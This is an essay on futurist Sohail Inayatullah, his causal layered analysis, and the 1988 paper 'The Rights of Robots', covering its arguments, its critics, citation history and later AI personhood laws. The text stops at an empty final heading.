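# Sohail Inayatullah on robot rights and the futures of artificial intelligence

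## Inayatullah's career and methods in futures studies

Sohail Inayatullah (born 1958) is a political scientist who works in futures studies, the academic study of possible, probable and preferred futures and of the assumptions behind them. He is best known for causal layered analysis (CLA), a method for examining the worldviews and stories beneath a public issue. He and Phil McNally, a fellow planner at the Hawaii state courts, wrote *The Rights of Robots* (1988) ten years before Inayatullah published CLA in a journal. In it, they forecast that robots would have legal rights within 25 to 50 years. The years Inayatullah spent in Honolulu, working for the courts and studying at the University of Hawaii, are the background to both the forecast and the method.

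Jim Dator, who taught Inayatullah at Hawaii, explained in *Futures of Identity, Racism, and Diversity* (2004) that people in the field use the plural "futures" as a reminder that nobody can predict "the" future. Looking twenty to fifty years ahead, the span Dator had in mind, a researcher describes several alternative futures and asks which of them people want.

Inayatullah dates his interest to high school in Kuala Lumpur, where he saw an Alvin Toffler film in which a couple stroll through a forest to romantic music and turn out in the last scene to be robots. He retells the story in Milojević and Inayatullah (2026), *Love, Power, and Spirit*. He went to the University of Hawaii as an undergraduate in 1975, took a master's degree there, and completed his doctorate in 1990. From 1981 to 1991 he also worked as a planner and policy analyst at the Hawaii Judiciary, the state's court system,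 where he coordinated the foresight programme.

He is now a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan and editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Futures Studies*. He and Ivana Milojević founded Metafuture, through which they publish and teach. Metafuture's *Sohail Inayatullah* page credits him with more than 400 articles, chapters and essays. He also holds a UNESCO Chair in Futures Studies in Malaysia, which the Islamic University of Science Malaysia (USIM) hosted first and the International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM) hosts now. IIUM's *The Chairholder* page dates his tenure from 2016, though other accounts give 2015. In 1999 he held a different UNESCO Chair, at the University of Trier in Germany, and Tamkang's own chair in futures studies.

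### Futurists in a court system

Courts are an unusual employer for futurists, since judges decide cases by referring to earlier ones. In Hawaii, the leaders of the administration pushed for futures work. In 1972 the judiciary sponsored a citizens' conference on the administration of justice and invited futures researchers as well as lawyers. It later retained Dator to develop a research programme. His students wrote reports on the future of law, and some graduate students then interned in the planning office.

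The Hawaii Judiciary published its reasons in 1981 in a handbook called *Comprehensive Planning in the Hawaii Judiciary*. Its planners argued that society was changing too fast for the past to be much of a guide, so the courts should weigh decisions by their consequences and rely less on precedent. They were nearly as doubtful about ordinary forecasting. Trends change direction and, worse, a forecast can alter what it describes, because people who believe it try to bring it about or stop it. The planners therefore considered a plan based on one forecast fragile, and wanted several alternative futures with a strategy ready for each.

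They adopted emerging issue analysis to find material for those futures. An emerging issue is one that decision makers hardly notice yet but that could have a large effect later. The technique assumes that issues grow along an S-shaped curve. At first there are a few scattered events, usually among innovators or people on the margins. Then the events multiply and a trend becomes visible. By the time growth slows, most of the benefit or damage has already happened and officials can only manage the crisis. An institution has the most influence, at the lowest cost, at the bottom of the curve, when it also has the least evidence.

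The handbook's procedure was tentative. Interns would search a wide range of literature for discoveries, anomalies and unprecedented situations. Court staff would then rate each item for probability and importance, and the university and the law school would write up the likely effects of the items that passed. The planners recognized that screening out improbable items might discard the surprises the process was meant to catch. Robot rights illustrates this risk. Inayatullah's *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies* (1992) lists it among the programme's "long range, high impact, but low probability" issues, along with the secession of Hawaii and the sentencing implications of natural brain drugs. In 1988 he and McNally had called robot rights a strong possibility.

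Inayatullah recalled that, after a shift of power inside the courts, management soon moved the programme's researchers from distant issues to trends: the future of attorneys, the family, particular regions of Hawaii, and especially the caseload. Research on whether the courts would have the resources to handle a growing number of cases helped administrators justify budgets, and futures research gained a standing that it had not gained from philosophical questions. By the time of the robot paper, McNally and Inayatullah could list caseload forecasts, studies of how proposed laws would affect the courts, and a newsletter, *Nu Hou Kanawai: Justice Horizons*, which reviewed new technologies and social changes for a legal readership. Robot rights was the only long-term issue they had continued to study.

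They lost some credibility because of it. The two men wrote of "constant ridicule", of officials who doubted an agency that would fund such research, and of fellow futurists who thought them blind to the economic harm robots might do. In 2026 Milojević and Inayatullah gave a warmer account, describing jurists as fascinated by AI because they understood how easily a machine could take over decisions that follow precedent. The two accounts may concern different things, since a judge can be curious about automated rulings and still find the idea of a robot plaintiff ridiculous. The account written at the time is better evidence of how people received the idea of robot rights.

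Inayatullah wrote about the programme repeatedly. Metafuture's *Articles by Sohail Inayatullah* page lists pieces from 1983 to 1994, including "A Decade of Forecasting" (1989), written with James Monma. In the 1992 paper he admits, against his own interest, several problems with the programme, which makes his account easier to believe than a list of successes would be. Managers wanted one future and a plan, but the researchers kept giving them a range of futures and more information than they had asked for. The futurists wrote in the language of social science and never turned their scenarios into court rules, statutes or written policies. They claimed to raise awareness of the future, but Inayatullah conceded that this could not be measured. He also acknowledged that institutions often keep futurists for show, as proof that they plan rationally.

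Inayatullah thought no planner could remove one difficulty: lawyers learn to reason from precedent and tend to see tradition as what holds a society together, so a researcher who asks what the courts ought to become looks to them like a social engineer. Yet he argued that courts are well suited to futures research, because most judges serve long terms and need not think about the next election.

The programme's most public event was the Hawaii Judicial Foresight Congress of 6 to 8 January 1991. Inayatullah reported its process and results in *Judicial foresight in the Hawaii judiciary* (1991). The chief justice had proposed the congress, and judges, lawyers, administrators and members of the public took part. They recommended more mediation, dispute-resolution forums suited to Hawaii's cultures, and judicial outreach. A commission received the recommendations, and Inayatullah worried in print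 that it might produce only a glossy volume of proceedings. The idea spread to other states. By its own account, Dator's Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies has worked directly with ten other state judiciaries.

### Sarkar and neo-humanism

Inayatullah got the idea that a machine might have a mind from P.R. Sarkar, an Indian philosopher and spiritual teacher he has written about throughout his career. Little in the court's planning manual suggests it. In his ethical doctrine, which he called neo-humanism, Sarkar asked people to outgrow their attachment to nation, religion and class, and to extend moral concern beyond humans to animals, plants and the rest of existence. He still ranked human life higher because it is rare and precious, but he wanted people to consider animals and plants when making decisions about food or economic development.

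The ethics rest on Sarkar's view, as McNally and Inayatullah summarised it, that mind is present in all things by degrees: most developed in humans, less in animals, less again in plants, and least in rocks. Sarkar saw evolution as the growth of that mind towards full awareness. He placed technology on the same scale and forecast that as it became subtler it would become a better carrier of mind, much as a brain is. If everything already has some degree of mind, there is no need to ask whether a machine could ever gain one from mindless matter. The 1988 paper also offers some grounds for robot rights that don't depend on this view.

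### Causal layered analysis

In late May 1990, Inayatullah spoke about the Hawaii courts at a World Futures Studies Federation conference in Budapest. In another talk there, Richard Slaughter, an Australia-based futurist, divided futures work into levels running from popular alarm down to theories of knowledge. Inayatullah later wrote that he noticed these levels could serve as a procedure as well as a way to sort other people's work. Metafuture's *CLA Basics* page dates the method to the late 1980s, but the Budapest story and a first dated workshop in 1993 suggest that analysts could not have used it until the early 1990s.

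CLA draws on older ideas. In *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader* (2004), Inayatullah describes a long argument within his department at Hawaii. Empiricists wanted better data, while poststructuralists thought the data trivial until somebody asked whose categories had produced it. An interpretive school wanted shared meaning, and Dator's group wanted theory that people could apply. Inayatullah changed sides every few years, and CLA has a place for each approach. From Johan Galtung, a peace researcher who taught there, he took the idea that old civilisational codes lie beneath the daily actions of nations. CLA's vertical arrangement came from Sarkar, who developed an Indian tradition in which the mind consists of shells and a person reaches truths by moving inward through them.

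*Causal Layered Analysis*, which Inayatullah published in the journal *Futures* in 1998, sets out the method. Its premise is that how people frame a problem determines which solutions they will consider and who they think should act. The analyst works through four levels, as in a 1994 seminar that Inayatullah describes, held for a faculty at Southern Cross University in Australia.

The top level, the litany, consists of headlines, data and the official description of a problem, which are often exaggerated and seldom questioned. At Southern Cross the litany was falling enrolments. The professors saw the fall as something happening to them from outside, and thought the government should act, perhaps by paying for more scholarships.

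The next level down is the system, which the 1998 paper calls social causes, the economic, political and historical factors that explain the data. The participants proposed that staff were too busy with research, that a job boom was drawing students away, or that there were fewer students to recruit. The remedies became further study or a partnership with industry. In Inayatullah's view, most policy analysts and newspaper commentators stop at this level, where they question the figures but not the framing.

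At the third level, worldview, the analyst looks for the assumptions that make the system seem natural and that persist whoever is in charge. The faculty asked whether conventional education still suited the job market or students' experience of the world, and the remedy expanded into rethinking the institution's purpose. The fourth level, myth or metaphor, consists of stories and images that people feel before they reason about them. Images of the university as a prison and as a garden of knowledge both came up.

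The analyst then has to work back up through the layers. Inayatullah warned that without this step the exercise produces better categories but not wiser policies. The Southern Cross group developed their garden metaphor into a vision of the university they wanted. To complete the process, they would have had to say what teaching and structure a garden requires, which partners and funds could support it, and what figure should replace enrolments as the headline measure. Inayatullah does not report that they did so, or what happened to enrolments afterwards. The seminar is clear enough as an explanation of the procedure, but nobody could judge from it whether the procedure works.

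Inayatullah ran a second session at the same university, with senior managers, about a cut in government funding. He called it the least satisfying of all the analyses he had done. The managers could hardly think about money except as administrators, because their jobs depended on thinking that way.

The paper's subtitle is "poststructuralism as method". Poststructuralism, in the form Inayatullah took from Michel Foucault, holds that the categories people use to describe the world have a history and serve some people better than others. In his example of population, a forecaster asks how many people there will be, while a poststructuralist asks why anyone is counting "population" and not "community", and why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption. Inayatullah turned this approach into a set of questions about who gains from a description and who is silenced by it, how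 it prevailed over alternatives, what other pasts and futures it hides, and how another civilisation would divide up the same subject. He knew that strict poststructuralists would object to turning their ideas into a method. He also disagreed with their tendency to treat all perspectives as equal, since CLA ranks some as deeper.

The questions also changed his view of what scenarios were for. In the courts, discussion had often turned into arguments over whose forecast was more reliable. By 1992 Inayatullah was recommending that planners use the future to make the present look strange, as one arrangement among many and so open to change. In the 1998 paper on CLA, he gave robot rights as an example, which can serve this purpose whether or not any robot ever acquires a right. He wrote that the idea forces people to see rights as the outcome of hard political battles and to ask what life is.

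## The 1988 argument that robots will have legal rights

McNally and Inayatullah published *The Rights of Robots* in 1988 in the peer-reviewed journal *Futures*. That summer the magazine *Whole Earth Review* (1988) printed a version with the line "Robot suffrage — the time is near". A third text is on Metafuture's website under the paper's subtitle, *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. Their wording varies. McNally and Inayatullah's complaint of "constant ridicule" comes from the online text, as do the quotations below. Harris (2022) reports in *The History of AI Rights Research* that the phrase in the journal was "constant cynicism".

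The forecast of 25 to 50 years pointed to a date between 2013 and 2038. The two planners were inconsistent about how sure they were, calling robot rights a "strong possibility" and "an eventuality" but elsewhere writing only that robots "may" have them. They did not explain how they arrived at the dates.

They argue that rights are conventions that reflect power, and that past extensions of rights seemed absurd beforehand. They also argue that some traditions value things for what they are rather than for their likeness to humans, and that people will come to perceive machines as alive. They conclude that robots will probably gain rights, though not necessarily the same ones as humans.

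### Rights as conventions

For the first step they relied on Christopher Stone's 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?* Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. He observed that each extension of rights had seemed "a bit unthinkable" until it happened, and that people mistake the exclusion of a group for a fact of nature when it is a convention that supports the existing order. In 1854 California's highest court ruled that Chinese people could not testify against white men, claiming that nature had marked them as inferior. In 1875 a Wisconsin court told the first woman who tried to practise law there that nature had made women for the home. In 1809 Chief Justice Marshall wondered whether anyone could sue in the name of a corporation, which he called a "mere legal entity".

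Stone also argued that such exclusions last because people resist giving a thing rights until they can value it for itself, which they find hard to do while it has no rights. A proposal to give it rights therefore sounds odd, frightening or laughable, and Stone suspected that people laugh partly because they sense that the claim is sound. People had often laughed at McNally and Inayatullah, but this doesn't show that they were right, since people also laugh at bad ideas. Stone mentioned machines once, in a footnote, where he hoped readers could see how his analysis might apply to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

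The two planners argued that capitalism needed people and places to exploit, and that its defenders justified the exploitation by describing women, workers, colonies and nature as less than human. They thought robots now occupied the same position.

Stone's history shows that "unthinkable" is a poor reason for rejecting a proposal. It gives much weaker support to a forecast, because his examples are mostly proposals that succeeded, and a fair test would also count those that stayed unthinkable. Some changes have gone in the other direction. The legal scholar Clarence Morris, whom McNally and Inayatullah quote at length, recalled that people once prosecuted animals and objects. When they stopped, beasts and trees lost their legal duties, and Westerners concluded that nature had no legal rights either. Stone himself noted that one could describe liberal abortion law as returning the foetus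 to rightlessness.

Robots also differ from most of the groups that gained rights. In *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) listed the revolts by which rights had spread: peasants against feudalism, aristocrats against kings, workers against the bourgeoisie, women against men. Nearly all of these groups fought for themselves. A robot could do the same only if it wanted rights. Otherwise it would depend on human advocates, as a river does. Inayatullah still expected robots to gain rights, but explained there that he and McNally had written the paper more to show that rights are conventions. Stone's history is enough to show that, whether or not robots ever gain rights.

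### Traditions that value things for themselves

Second, McNally and Inayatullah argued that robots, like animals and plants, should have rights because of what they are in themselves. They drew on Sarkar's neo-humanism, on a Buddhist view of all beings as persons, and on American Indian thought, in which the collective includes rocks, trees and animals as well as the tribe. They admitted that neither the Buddha nor his disciples had worked out any rights for robots.

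McNally and Inayatullah's only evidence about American Indian thought is *The Primal Mind*, a book by Jamake Highwater, who claimed Blackfoot and Cherokee heritage. In 1984 the Native American activist Hank Adams exposed Highwater in *Akwesasne Notes* as a writer named J Marks who was not Native American, as Alex Jacobs recounts in *Fool's Gold*. McNally and Inayatullah cited him four years later without comment. Some Native traditions may well hold the view he described, but his book is not good evidence that they do.

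Sarkar's position raises a different problem. If everything is alive, and being alive is the ground for rights, then a toaster qualifies as well as a robot, and a court cannot choose between them. One could reply, using his grades of mind, that a thing deserves consideration in proportion to how much mind it has. But somebody would then have to measure how much mind a given machine has, and the authors proposed no way to do so. The reply also makes humans the standard again, since a robot would rise on Sarkar's scale by becoming more like a brain.

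Other writers have asked whether arguments for the rights of rivers and forests can also apply to machines. According to Harris, Joshua Gellers concluded that an ethics centred on living things can support rights for nature but not for inorganic machines, while an ethics centred on whole ecosystems might support both. Harris also reports that the philosopher Kaufman argued in 1994 that anyone who credits plants and ecosystems with interests must either credit machines with them too or hold that only things with minds have interests. McNally and Inayatullah could accept either position, because they took from Sarkar the view that everything has a mind. A reader who doesn't share that view needs another reason to think that machines have interests.

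### Machines that seem alive

The third step is a prediction about what people will believe. McNally and Inayatullah took much of it from *Frankenstein unbound* (1981), in which the Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig asked how the law might deal with intelligent machines that cause harm. He had collected claims that machines could, at least in theory, learn from their mistakes, reproduce and repair themselves without limit. He also cited J.G. Kemeny, who listed six marks of living matter: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a natural composition. Kemeny concluded that machines had all six. McNally and Inayatullah repeat this without asking how a manufactured object could have a natural composition.

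McNally and Inayatullah anticipated religious and humanist objections. A religious critic would reply that God gives souls to people and not to robots. A humanist would reply that life is flesh and blood, and that a machine imitating a person is like B.F. Skinner's pigeons, which learned to hit a ball back and forth without really playing ping-pong. McNally and Inayatullah did not refute either objection, but predicted that both would lose their instinctive force as people lived with robots, much as people had come to see human traits in their pets. They cited ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s to parody a therapist. It picked up key phrases and returned encouraging, noncommittal replies, and Weizenbaum was shocked when people became emotionally involved with it.

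ELIZA is good evidence that people readily attribute understanding to machines, but the attribution is unreliable, since McNally and Inayatullah themselves stated that such programs were clearly not thinking. A machine can seem alive even if nothing can go well or badly for it, and then it has no interests for a right to protect. Perception might be enough to support a forecast that robots will have rights, because legislators act on what they and their voters believe. But McNally and Inayatullah also claimed that robots *should* have rights, and outside Sarkar's philosophy that claim needs machines with interests. They mostly just asserted that such machines would exist, writing that the robot of tomorrow would "undoubtedly" have many of the senses, emotions and fears that existing robots lacked.

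Their timeline makes the difficulty worse. They expected that by 2100 robots would differ from humans only in physical form. On that timeline, robots could gain rights decades before they resembled humans that closely.

### What a holder of rights can do

The authors took their definition of a legal right from Stone. At a minimum, some public authority must be prepared to review actions that conflict with the right. Stone then set three further conditions for calling something a holder of legal rights:

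1. It can bring legal actions at its own behest.
2. The court must take injury to it into account when deciding whether to grant relief.
3. The relief must run to its benefit.

He illustrated them with two slave societies. In one, if someone beats a slave, the master can sue for the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue and receive damages based on the slave's own pain and suffering. Both laws discourage beatings, but only the second gives the slave rights.

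Under the common law that Stone described, a polluted stream is in the position of the slave whose master sues. Only a human with rights in the water, such as a downstream landowner, can sue. That owner may not care, may also be a polluter, or may depend on the polluter for a living. If the pollution costs a hundred owners $100 a year each, perhaps none will think a lawsuit worth the trouble, although the total is $10,000. If somebody does sue, the court weighs one set of human economic interests against another and does not consider the fish. The winner keeps the damages. Stone imagined a polluter doing $10,000 of harm a year to a stream but only $3,000 to the owners who sue. If stopping costs more than $3,000, the polluter can pay them and keep polluting. If the stream had rights, it could sue through a guardian, and the damages would pay for restocking and dredging.

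McNally and Inayatullah extended this to machines. They wrote that the law treated damage to a robot like damage to a car, but that a lawyer might one day argue that the robot talks, that someone loves it, and that the robot itself has been injured. A guardian could sue on the robot's behalf, as one can for a child.

Stone's conditions make robot rights easier to imagine than the paper's emphasis on life suggests. He counted corporations, trusts and ships among existing rights-holders, though none of them is alive. A legislature could give robots a similar status for convenience, without settling any question about their minds. The forecast could therefore come true even if the argument's third step failed.

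### How robot rights would emerge

Rights do not simply appear in court, so McNally and Inayatullah borrowed a theory of how they develop. Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, had drawn it in 1980 from studies of the rights of children, women and disabled people, among others. It has seven stages, and the authors applied the first four to robots in some detail:

1. People come to picture the potential rights-holder as rational. A robot would have to appear as an actor with intentions.
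2. Supporters develop an ideology to justify the change. Scientists, philosophers, science fiction writers and perhaps futurists would argue that robots are a legitimate category of life.
3. Authority over the potential rights-holder begins to shift. Universities, businesses and the military might come into conflict over robots.
4. Social networks form. Support groups for robots would appear, and leading scientists would join political organisations.
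5. The new rights-holders gain access to lawyers.
6. Legal representation becomes routine.
7. Government uses its own processes to represent them.

The first stage of Milner's model requires rationality. This conflicts with what McNally and Inayatullah had already argued, that robots should have rights for what they are and that in the Eastern view rationality does not define life. They noticed the conflict and conceded that, because the West is dominant, robots might gain no rights until people saw them as rational. Non-Western traditions may explain why robots ought to have rights, but on this account they do little to bring those rights about. Inayatullah repeated Milner's stages in 1998 and called them "somewhat limiting", because rights also depend on how a civilisation understands space, time and other beings.

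The model also lacks a reason for powerful people to agree. McNally and Inayatullah supplied one by arguing that robots will gain rights only in so far as this strengthens the capitalist system, a link they described as unfortunate. They thought robots were most likely to gain rights in a crisis, when anarchy and legal unpredictability threaten the system, and that AI and robotics might themselves cause one. The claim is thinly supported, since they never described the crisis or explained why a government facing one would give robots rights instead of banning them or making their owners pay for any harm. It also fits poorly with their hope that robot rights will bring a new respect for all things, because a legal status that suits business need not make people treat rivers, for example, any better.

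The authors saw early signs of robot rights in the economy, quoting a report that Swedish employers paid the same taxes for robots as for human workers and that some Japanese companies paid union dues for robots. Supporters might argue that robots earned rights by their labour. The authors listed reproduction, an income, time off, trial by a jury of computers, and protection from having the power cut among the rights that robots or their companions might demand.

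### A robot guard under six kinds of law

The authors took from Lehman-Wilzig six existing bodies of law that courts might apply to robots: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children and agency. They mention a robot guard that shoots an intruder, but analyze the example only under product liability. To apply the other five to it, a reader has to combine their general remarks with rules from elsewhere, several of which appear in a lecture by Lehman-Wilzig (2007).

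Under product liability, the robot guard is a machine. "The Rights of Robots" predicts that liability would fall on the manufacturer and also on importers, wholesalers, retailers, installers, repairers, inspectors and certifiers. It expects manufacturers to argue that the guard was alive, because it had reprogrammed itself or its new owner had reprogrammed it, and that the robot should therefore pay. Since a robot has no money, whichever other defendant could afford the bill would have to pay it.

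McNally and Inayatullah thought the law on dangerous animals would become relevant once robots could move about. In the case of the guard, it would shift attention from the manufacturer to the keeper. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* lists keeping wild or dangerous animals among the few activities that still carry strict liability, under which the keeper is liable without proof of fault. The owner of an armed robot might then be liable however careful he had been, subject to any defence he had against a trespasser. In the passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote, Lehman-Wilzig admitted that the difference in liability would be fairly small. He still considered this the critical step, because the law would now be treating the robot as conscious, and he thought progress to the higher categories was then inevitable. The history of animals suggests otherwise, since ancient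 Jewish law already distinguished a goring ox from a docile sheep, as Lehman-Wilzig noted in the lecture, and oxen have not reached a higher legal category since.

On slavery, the paper cites the rule that a slave cannot sue and predicts that owners would blame the robot by claiming it understood what it did. The lecture adds rules that would decide the guard's case. In Jewish law, masters were not liable for injuries their slaves caused, because slaves could understand the consequences of their behaviour. The guard's owner would therefore owe nothing. Roman law accepted this reasoning for criminal but not civil liability, so a Roman owner would escape punishment but still pay damages.

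Diminished capacity covers people who are legally independent but less able to understand what they are doing. A court might ask whether the robot guard knew that it was firing at a person and that a bullet could kill, though McNally and Inayatullah didn't raise those questions. They doubted that the category would fit, because they expected robots to be highly intelligent and thought the real uncertainty would be their ethics. Lehman-Wilzig pointed out that nobody may kill or maim a person of diminished capacity, so the category would also prevent the owner from simply scrapping the guard.

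McNally and Inayatullah preferred to classify robots as children, since a robot might resemble a "whiz kid", with high brain power and low wisdom. They did not apply this category to the shooting, but a court that did might consider the robot guard too immature to bear full blame, and ask who had been supervising it and why they had given it a gun. A child can also sue through a guardian, which would partly meet Stone's conditions.

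In agency law, one party acts for another, under the other's orders. Lehman-Wilzig thought this "tailor-made" for robots, because an agent can be a slave, an infant or an insane person, and does not have to accept the job. A company that told the guard to protect its warehouse would be the principal, and would be responsible for a shooting within those orders. The paper does not include this example or the harder case of a guard whose orders did not cover shooting anyone. The authors found agency useful but doubted that anyone could forecast the legal principles of a changing society, and they thought robots might need entirely new principles.

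They considered slavery the most likely of the six, given how nations, races and sexes already dominate one another. This is hard to reconcile with their forecast of legal rights, because a slave in their account has no legal status. They thought a robot might still gain standing if an owner or manufacturer facing a lawsuit argued that the robot understood its actions. If a court agreed, the robot could then pursue a case of its own. This is the most concrete mechanism in the paper, but American slavery shows how it can fail. Lehman-Wilzig writes that American law held slaves answerable for their crimes. Yet Stone recounts that a Virginia court in 1858 struck down a provision in a will that let slaves choose between freedom and public sale, ruling that slaves had no legal capacity to choose.

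The six categories have a more basic limitation as evidence for robot rights, which is that they mostly help a court decide who pays when a robot harms someone, while Stone's conditions concern harm to the robot. Lehman-Wilzig explained in the lecture that his 1981 article dealt mainly with culpability, "the other side of the coin" from rights.

### Automated courts

As court planners, McNally and Inayatullah also expected computers to change the judiciary. Judges would first use computers to find precedents, and later use a legal reasoning program for assistance. Eventually lawyers would enter the facts, a computer would decide the case, and human judges might be necessary only on appeal. They cited a method by Anthony D'Amato that treats the facts of a case as variables in a regression and tests whether they fit better with past wins for the plaintiff or for the defendant.

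McNally and Inayatullah thought people might trust a robot judge because of the magic and authority of the machine. But they warned that fairness is a political issue and that automation would at first move power from judges to programmers. They called a robot lawyer arguing before a robot judge, with robots as plaintiff and defendant, "presently ludicrous", but said it might happen one day.

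## Responses to the paper and the state of its forecast, 1988 to 2026

### The ridicule and Inayatullah's reply

Ten years after "The Rights of Robots" appeared, Inayatullah blamed it on "the folly of youth" and called it his most ridiculed piece of writing. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when people in Pakistan lacked human rights, economic rights and the right to their own language and culture. Hazel Henderson, a futurist and critic of conventional economics, agreed to join an internet discussion list only if nobody discussed the rights of robots.

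In the same 1998 essay he considered several explanations for this reaction. He quoted Dator's view that a useful comment about the future ought to sound ridiculous. He also conceded to his critics that the idea perhaps upsets people because they already know the world is unjust and can picture one in which technology has rights and street children do not. Finally, he suspected that people think of rights as zero-sum, so that giving a robot rights must leave somebody else with fewer.

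He countered this with the hope of an "ecology of rights", in which extending rights to one group strengthens those of others, though he put it as a question and did not explain how it would work. The essay also calls for a world government that would guarantee basic human rights, including language, religion and purchasing power, so he was plainly not advocating for robots instead of people. That is a fair answer to the Pakistani colleagues, although they could still disagree with his priorities.

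The rest of his reply is about exclusion. People deny rights to robots because they regard them as other and not sentient, and he saw this as an example of how people treat any humans, animals or whole civilisations they regard that way. By the end of the essay, "our friends the robots" refers to anyone so different that people assume they should have no rights. This makes the reply easier to accept but less useful as support for the forecast, because a reader can agree with all of it and still think that no machine should ever have rights.

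### Whether robot rights distract from harm to people

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) made a complaint similar to the Pakistani colleagues', though they did not cite Inayatullah. They argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. In their view, being human means living in a body and among other people, and machines are things people use in doing so, as a blind person uses a cane. They admitted that anyone who regards a human as a very complicated machine has no reason to refuse rights to an equally complicated robot, but they rejected that view of humans.

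Their practical objection does not depend on their philosophical argument. They wrote that companies and governments use real machines in ways that hurt people while scholars debate imaginary ones. They cited racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, robot vacuum cleaners that map the inside of homes, and badly paid workers who label images so that a system can appear autonomous. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described how a delivery robot blocked her way onto the pavement and trapped her in the road. They compared asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights to "protecting the gun instead of the victim".

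Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, called this a false dichotomy, since a society can pursue robot rights and human welfare together. Inayatullah made much the same argument in his zero-sum reply. The argument works for rights but less well for attention, because a researcher who spends a year on robot rights does not spend it on biased software. However, Birhane and van Dijk did not measure how much attention the debate takes up, and the amount is probably small. The systematic search that Harris worked from found only 294 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities.

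Rights really can be zero-sum in one kind of case, which the 1998 essay does not address. If a delivery robot were a legal person and took the blame for injuring a pedestrian, its owner might avoid paying. Gellers reports that Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two co-authors warned in 2017 that people could use robots in this way to avoid liability. McNally and Inayatullah had predicted in 1988 that owners would try to shift blame onto their robots. They treated this blame-shifting as a route to robot rights, but the injured pedestrian would have good reason to object to it.

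Birhane and van Dijk also rejected the argument from exclusion, which they found in the work of David Gunkel, a professor of communication technology. Gunkel had quoted a list of groups that people once defined as less than human: slaves, women, "other races", children and foreigners. The list comes from the 1988 paper, though Birhane and van Dijk traced it to Stone. They replied that slavery was wrong because it reduced people to instruments, and that robots are the clearest example of instruments, so adding them to the list degrades the humans on it. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the history of slavery to show that robots deserve rights. It is less of a problem for Inayatullah's more modest claim that rights are conventions, and anyone who shares Sarkar's belief that machines have some degree of mind would reject the premise that robots are merely instruments.

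### Who read the paper

When Harris checked Google Scholar in 2021, 82 works had cited the 1988 paper and 78 had cited Lehman-Wilzig's article from the same journal. Harris also searched the full text of 270 of the 294 publications and found the name "Inayatullah" in 11 (4.1%). Nobody checked those hits by hand, so a few may refer to something else.

Dator and Inayatullah kept citing the paper, and many of the other citations about robot rights appeared in futures journals. It also had some readers elsewhere. In 2001 a writer named Sudia drew on it and on personal communication with Inayatullah for a "Blueprint for a synthetic citizen". Another author used it in a study of rights and artificial life in the video game *The Sims*. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher whose work on robot rights became prominent, cited it in 2010.

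Lawrence Solum, a law professor, had far more readers. Solum's 1992 essay asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and whether one should have constitutional rights for its own sake. By 2021 the essay had 628 citations, and Solum's name appeared in 27 of the 270 publications. Solum cited neither McNally and Inayatullah nor Lehman-Wilzig. Harris thinks Solum was more widely read mainly because Solum worked in legal academia and published in a mainstream law review, while the earlier writers on the subject did neither.

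That seems right, but other things probably helped too. Harris suggests that Solum gained readers by dealing with objections in detail and by combining a remote question about personhood with a pressing one about liability. He doubts that the word "robots" put many people off the 1988 paper. Solum's later date does not explain much either, because Curtis Karnow, a practising lawyer, wrote on electronic personhood in 1994 and attracted much less attention. More than half of Solum's citations date from 2018 to 2021.

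The paper's influence is more visible in some later books on robot rights than in others. Gellers combined environmental law, Stone's argument and non-Western thought to make a case for robot rights, much as McNally and Inayatullah had, but his index lists Stone and Lehman-Wilzig and not McNally or Inayatullah. Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018), by contrast, cites and discusses the paper. It also shares a theme with the 1998 essay. According to the Times Higher Education review, Gunkel reminds readers that people also found rights for animals, and for every previously excluded human group, ridiculous at first. Gellers drew on Gunkel at length, so some of McNally and Inayatullah's ideas may have reached him indirectly.

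Some later writing exaggerates the paper's official standing by claiming that the Hawaii Judiciary "debated" robot rights. Two of its planners, McNally and Inayatullah, studied the subject and stated that their views were not necessarily the Judiciary's.

### Legal personhood for AI

The forecast's window runs from 2013 to 2038, so more than half of it had passed by late 2026. The authors adopted Stone's test of whether a robot itself can sue, for its own injury and its own benefit. No country is known to have given a machine a legal status that meets this test.

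In news coverage, Saudi Arabia came closest to fulfilling the forecast when it granted "a citizenship" in 2017 to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Gellers quotes critics who called this a "careful piece of marketing" and, in Bryson's words, "obviously bullshit". Nothing suggests that the citizenship allowed Sophia to sue anyone who damaged it.

The European Parliament made a more serious proposal in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Gunkel (2020) notes that more than 250 scientists, engineers and AI professionals signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that robots are only tools. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and adopted a liability proposal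 stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah forbade government bodies in the state to recognise the personhood of AI, land, bodies of water, plants or animals, a list that includes most of what Stone and Sarkar wanted to protect. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood and marriage.

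These laws count against the forecast, although a later legislature could repeal them. The Hawaii planners still deserve some credit, because in 1988 robot rights was an emerging issue in their sense, and a generation later legislators thought it worth mentioning in a statute. It is hard to say how much credit, since the lists in the Idaho and Utah laws suggest that lawmakers may have been thinking at least as much about lakes as about machines.

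Stone's proposal for rights of nature has done much better than its extension to robots. Ecuador wrote such rights into its constitution in 2008. Gellers also counts the Whanganui River in New Zealand and the Atrato in Colombia among natural entities with legally recognised rights, and reports that nearly 100 American municipal ordinances invoking rights of nature had passed or were pending from 2006 onwards. This supports the 1988 argument that the boundary of rights is a convention people can change. But the rivers had communities ready to speak for them, whereas a robot usually has an owner with a financial interest in keeping it as property.

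### Rights for whose benefit?

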